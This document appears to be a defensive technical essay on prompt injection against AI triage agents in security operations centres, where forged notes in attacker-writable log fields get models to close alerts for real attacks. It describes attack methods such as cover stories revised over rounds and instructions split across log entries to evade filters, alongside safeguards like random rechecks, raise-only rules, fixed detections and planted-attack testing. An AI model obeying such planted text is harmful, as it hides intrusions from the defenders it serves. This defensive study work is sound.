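Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often working analysts catch a verdict that planted text has changed. Researchers could use Wilson's method to measure this by giving analysts the output of a triage agent after changing a single attacker-controlled field, and counting how many notice.

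### When approval adds information

Suppose the agent handling alert 4127 treats the forged note as genuine and asks an analyst for permission to close the alert. The approval screen states that the flagged request was part of an authorised security test. If the screen shows nothing except this explanation, which the attacker designed to be convincing, the analyst can judge only whether it sounds plausible.

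In the notation used earlier, the agent's verdict is v = g(t, u), where t is the trusted fields and u is the text from outsiders. An analyst who sees only the verdict makes a decision

d = h(v),

so the evidence can affect the decision only through the agent. An analyst who also sees the record makes a decision

d = h(v, t, u).

Now the analyst can notice that the supposed authorisation is in the User-Agent field, where no security team would record one. The attacker's text could still mislead the analyst, but the analyst can ask the security team whether the test exists, and the attacker can't write the team's reply.

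Nakajima recommends that a human use a checklist to verify that the agent's response has the right format, contains no suspicious commands, and stays within the expected scope. These checks could expose an attempt to make the agent run a program. But they cover only the response, so a neatly formatted report that the scan found no threats would pass. To catch a hiding attack, the reviewer also has to look at the scheduled tasks.

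Better explanations from the agent may not help reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A fluent paragraph about an authorised test could therefore make reviewers' approval decisions worse. Linking each claim to the data field it came from would make checking easier.

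Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same paper. The analyst's first judgement then can't depend on the agent's account, but this takes time. If a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, spending two minutes on each would take about 33 hours, or more than four eight-hour shifts. Two minutes is also a low estimate, since Google puts a typical manual analysis at 30 minutes.

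Independent approval is therefore too much work for routine closures, but it can work for rare and drastic actions. Before an agent changes a DNS record, for example, the approval screen could show the old address, the new one and who owns each, taken from systems that the attacker can't write to. Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

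## Keeping verdicts reliable when the model can be deceived

A read-only triage agent can still hide an intrusion, because a playbook or a busy analyst may close any alert it labels harmless. Separating instructions from evidence doesn't prevent this either. A SOC can rely less on the agent's verdicts or make false ones easier to find.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, and 20 are real attacks that each carry text meant to get the alert closed. The agent closes 90% of the 980 harmless alerts, about the share that models closed in simulations for *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. At the 68% suppression rate that Pandey and Bhujang measured for gpt-4o-mini without defences, the agent also closes about 14 of the 20 attacks, leaving analysts 104 alerts to read. At the 15% they measured with tagged fields, it closes 3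 attacks and leaves 115 alerts.

Real attacks are usually much rarer. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Another 27% were attempts that compromised nothing. At 0.01%, a queue of 1,000 alerts a day would contain one true attack every ten days.

### Rechecking closed alerts at random

Analysts can reopen a random 5% of the closed alerts and investigate them from the original records. Each wrongly closed attack has a 95% chance of escaping the sample. If the agent closed 14 attacks, the chance of catching at least one is

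1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51, or 51%.

If it closed 3, the chance is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. The chances improve if the attacks continue.

| Attacks closed each day | Chance of catching at least one in a day | In a week |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 51% | 99% |
| 3 | 14% | 66% |
| 1 | 5% | 30% |

Random rechecking is therefore better at exposing a long campaign than at stopping a single intrusion. Even with 14 closed attacks, the daily sample contains 0.7 of them on average, so most stay closed. But once analysts find one, they can search the logs for the same text and reopen related alerts.

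The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only half, the 51% falls to 30%. Reviewing also takes a lot of time. The agent closes almost 900 alerts a day, so a 5% sample is about 45 alerts, or more than 22 hours of work at Google's estimate of 30 minutes each.

### Raise-only rules

Under a raise-only rule, the model can move an alert up the queue but can't lower its priority or close it, so a forged approval can't get an alert closed. In the example, the number of attacks the agent closes falls to zero at either suppression rate.

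The rule also removes much of the labour saving, because all 1,000 alerts stay open. Analysts would have to read the nearly 900 alerts that the agent used to close, which would take more than 440 hours a day at 30 minutes each. The agent could shorten that time by collecting the relevant records for them, but even then few teams could read the whole queue.

Alerts at the bottom would then go unread, which helps an intruder almost as much as closing them would. A raise-only rule doesn't fully protect an alert's position either. If the model raises 100 other alerts, the alert for a real attack can fall 100 places even though the model left it alone. An attacker could cause this with text that makes harmless alerts look urgent. To limit this, a team could spend part of each shift reviewing alerts in their original order. A raise-only rule is most practical for a small group of alerts where a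 false closure would be especially harmful, such as those about administrators' accounts.

### Detections the model cannot overrule

Fixed software can also decide which alerts the model may close. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested this in an environment modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Detection rules and measurements of normal behaviour gave each alert a risk score. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a score of 0.9 or more went to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 assessed the rest and could close an alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence.

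In three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 concluded. Whether the other 25 reached analysts depended on the model, which left at least one alert open for each. It also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, however, it closed every alert for 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it.

In a simpler arrangement where the model judged every alert, it hid 12 to 17 of 39 detected attacks, even though nobody had planted text to deceive it. Most of the improvement came from better detection before alerts reached the model. The limits on closing alerts kept four attacks from being hidden across the first three periods, but added 2.5 false alarms a day.

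If fixed rules kept the model from closing 80% of the attacks in the worked example, only 4 of the 20 would depend on the model's verdict. At the 68% suppression rate, the model would close about 3 attacks instead of 14.

An automated attacker also tried to hide seven attacks from the full system, revising its cover stories over four rounds, but it failed each time. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert the attacker was targeting, but each attack had also set off another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. The test was small, and seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. Still, it shows the benefit of independent detections, since an intruder has to explain away several records, including some to which they cannot add text.

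Fixed rules can't protect everything. Simple signatures in the simulation found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, so only rare and severe alerts can go straight to analysts. Rules also work best on attacks that people expected. The full system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

Teams also add exceptions to noisy detection rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. A triage agent should not be able to add them itself, because a wrong exception hides every future alert that matches it, not just one alert as a wrong closure does.

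Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool* describes an April 2026 test of nine small open models on log entries, including an exploit for Shellshock, an old flaw in a common command shell. Several models recognised the exploit but rated it as informational because the attacker had added a note calling it a test. The paper suggests correcting such verdicts with a fixed rule that escalates any event if the model's summary names an exploit of this kind. Searching the raw record would be safer, since a deceived model could leave the exploit out of its summary.

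### Evidence for a harmless verdict

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support a benign verdict. Software can then check who could have written those fields. In alert 4127, the supposed authorisation is in the User-Agent header, which the sender of the request writes, so the software would refuse to close the alert. To close it, the agent would have to find the test in the company's own schedule, which the attacker can't edit.

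This check establishes where the cited evidence came from, but not whether the model based its verdict on it. A model deceived by the forged note could instead cite the word "blocked" from the firewall, which is accurate and comes from a trusted field but doesn't show that the sender is harmless. In the *Dynamic Reasoning* simulations, two versions of a small model trained for triage almost always cited the attack's own events, yet closed 27% and 16% of the attack alerts.

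A stricter system would have software confirm the harmless explanation, for example by checking that the sender's address belongs to a registered scanner and that a test is under way. This works only for explanations that the company keeps records of. Many phishing and malware alerts have no trusted field to prove them harmless, so analysts would have to handle them.

Agents can also mistake an empty search result for evidence of safety, when it may only mean that they searched for the wrong thing. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five designs for an agent built on GPT-4.1, using 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

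The researchers then built AIDA, a system that dismisses an alert only when it has positive evidence of harmless activity or has completed enough of the investigation. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five earlier designs. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the earlier designs sent between 8.5% and 14.0%.

Nobody planted deceptive text in this test, and its attacks were unusually easy to separate from harmless activity. Two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Sending every alert from those two rules to analysts would have caught slightly more attacks than AIDA did, without using a model.

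Analysts who review a verdict still need the raw record beside the summary. The raw record takes longer to read and doesn't help with alerts that a playbook closes before anyone sees them.

### When the agent returns no verdict

The advice that malware scanners should never clear a file the model refuses to analyse also applies to alerts. A refusal, a timeout or a garbled answer should leave an alert open and marked as suspicious. Failed searches need a different label from searches that found nothing, as in AIDA, so that a lost connection isn't mistaken for an absence of evidence.

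This adds work even when nobody is attacking. If 3% of the analyses in the worked example failed, analysts would have up to 30 more alerts to read each day.

### A second model as checker

A SOC could require two models to agree before it closes an alert. The benefit depends on how often the same text deceives both:

P(both deceived) = P(first deceived) × P(second deceived, given that the first was).

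If each model has a 15% suppression rate and their errors are independent, an attack has a 2.25% chance (0.15 × 0.15) of deceiving both. Together they would wrongly close about one attack every two days, instead of the three a day that one model would close alone. If both have a 68% rate, they would still wrongly close about 9 of the 20 attacks each day. If every text that deceives the first model also deceives the checker, the SOC would still miss 3 or 14 attacks a day, depending on the rate.

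Tests suggest that the same deceptive text often works on several models. Three forged messages, including one from a supposed administrator, deceived all nine models that Wolf Solutions tested. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's experiment, a disguised log entry in a batch of ten succeeded against Qwen 2.5 7B in every run and against Mistral 7B in 98% of runs. These models were doing the original task, so a checking model told to look for manipulation might do better.

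Different designs can make the same errors even when no attacker is trying to deceive them. All five designs that Tsegai and colleagues first tested missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, they would have had only about 9 misses in common. They all used GPT-4.1, so some overlap was likely.

Asking a model to review its own work in the same conversation can make its verdicts less accurate. In one of the five designs, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. AIDA uses separate agents. One proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent changed 31 verdicts, and all 31 changes were correct.

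However, all 31 changes dismissed false alarms, and none caught an attack that the first agent had missed. A checker that can dismiss alerts saves analysts' time but gives an attacker another model to deceive. To guard against false closures, a checker should only be able to keep alerts open or reopen them.

Giving the checker different evidence is more promising than choosing a different model. But a checker that reads only trusted fields has the same drawback as AIOpsShield. It will often have too little evidence to agree with closing an alert, and an analyst will have to review each of those alerts. The extra computing costs little compared with analysts' time. AIDA, which uses several agents, cost about 11 cents per alert.

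### What vendors publish

None of the large vendors seems to publish how often its deployed agent closes alerts about real attacks. CrowdStrike advertises triage accuracy above 98% for Charlotte AI, which a footnote defines as agreement with the company's own expert analysts. When attacks are rare, accuracy can be high despite serious failures. In the worked example, an agent that closed every alert would be right 98% of the time and miss all 20 attacks.

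Google also compares its agent's verdicts with those of human analysts, according to Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps alert triage and investigation*. TechInformed notes that Google's announcement of the time saved gave no false-positive rates or results by customer. Microsoft gives customers a dashboard that shows the number of incidents handled, the average triage time, and the split between true and false positives. If that split is based on the agent's own verdicts, the dashboard would count an attack the agent wrongly closed as a false positive.

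Miss rates vary widely between tests run outside live use. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent at Amazon Web Services on replays based on real incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 2.9%, and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. The paper puts the miss rate of experienced human analysts at 10% to 15%. In a separate test, the five GPT-4.1 designs missed between 40% and 70% of attack alerts. Neither test included planted text, so a buyer can't use either to predict how often an attacker would deceive a commercial agent.

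An agent's miss rate matters more as it closes more alerts. UnderDefense's agent closes more than 95% of investigations automatically, according to the company's *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents* (2026). Security Arsenal advises customers to recheck a fixed percentage of closed alerts every week and calculate the miss rate themselves. Measuring the rate this way may take years at realistic attack rates. With one true attack every ten days and a 68% suppression rate, a month of 5% samples has only about a 10% chance of including a wrongly closed attack.

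### Testing with planted attacks

A team can get an answer sooner by planting its own attacks. It sends a harmless imitation of an attack to one of the company's public systems twice, once with a forged approval in a field that outsiders can write to and once without it, for comparison. The resulting records pass through the real firewall, parser and search before they reach the agent.

Seymour's work on a production pipeline is a model for this because it first establishes which fields reach the agents. The team should keep its list of test attacks outside the records. If the records contained a visible test marker, an attacker who learned it could copy it and have a real attack dismissed as a test.

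Tests need varied planted texts and attackers who revise them. Karanjai and colleagues split instructions across several log entries to evade filters that check each entry separately, and succeeded 76.4% of the time. In the *Dynamic Reasoning* simulations, cover stories got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close 22% of the targeted attacks on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The model had already closed another 19 attacks without any planted text.

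Teams that also train their models should keep some kinds of attack out of the training data and use them for testing. One small model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not seen. After further training that rewarded correct verdicts, six versions of the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of such alerts. A test using only familiar attacks would have missed much of this problem.

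Each text also needs repeated trials, because one model Wolf Solutions tested resisted the Shellshock note in one run and accepted it in the next. It takes about 300 independent trials without a failure to show that an agent's true failure rate is below 1%.

The tests are most useful when they run after every change to the model, its instructions or the log parser. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* describes an agent that checks new detection rules with synthetic events, and a vendor could test verdicts in a similar way. *Dynamic Reasoning* proposes running simulated attacks every night and raising a warning when a result is more than three standard deviations worse than usual.

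Watching the agent's normal output is a weaker substitute. Wolf Solutions suggests looking for unusual runs of benign verdicts, but in the worked example the daily number of harmless alerts closed would typically vary by about 9. Three extra closures would be too few to notice, and even 14 might not stand out. Counting closures separately for each type of alert would help, because a sudden rise in closed database-attack alerts is easier to notice than a small change in the total.

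Planted attacks take some analyst time because a properly working agent will escalate them. Software can withdraw each test once it has recorded the agent's verdict. The team also has to remove the tests from any memory the agent keeps, or the agent might later treat a real attack as another test.
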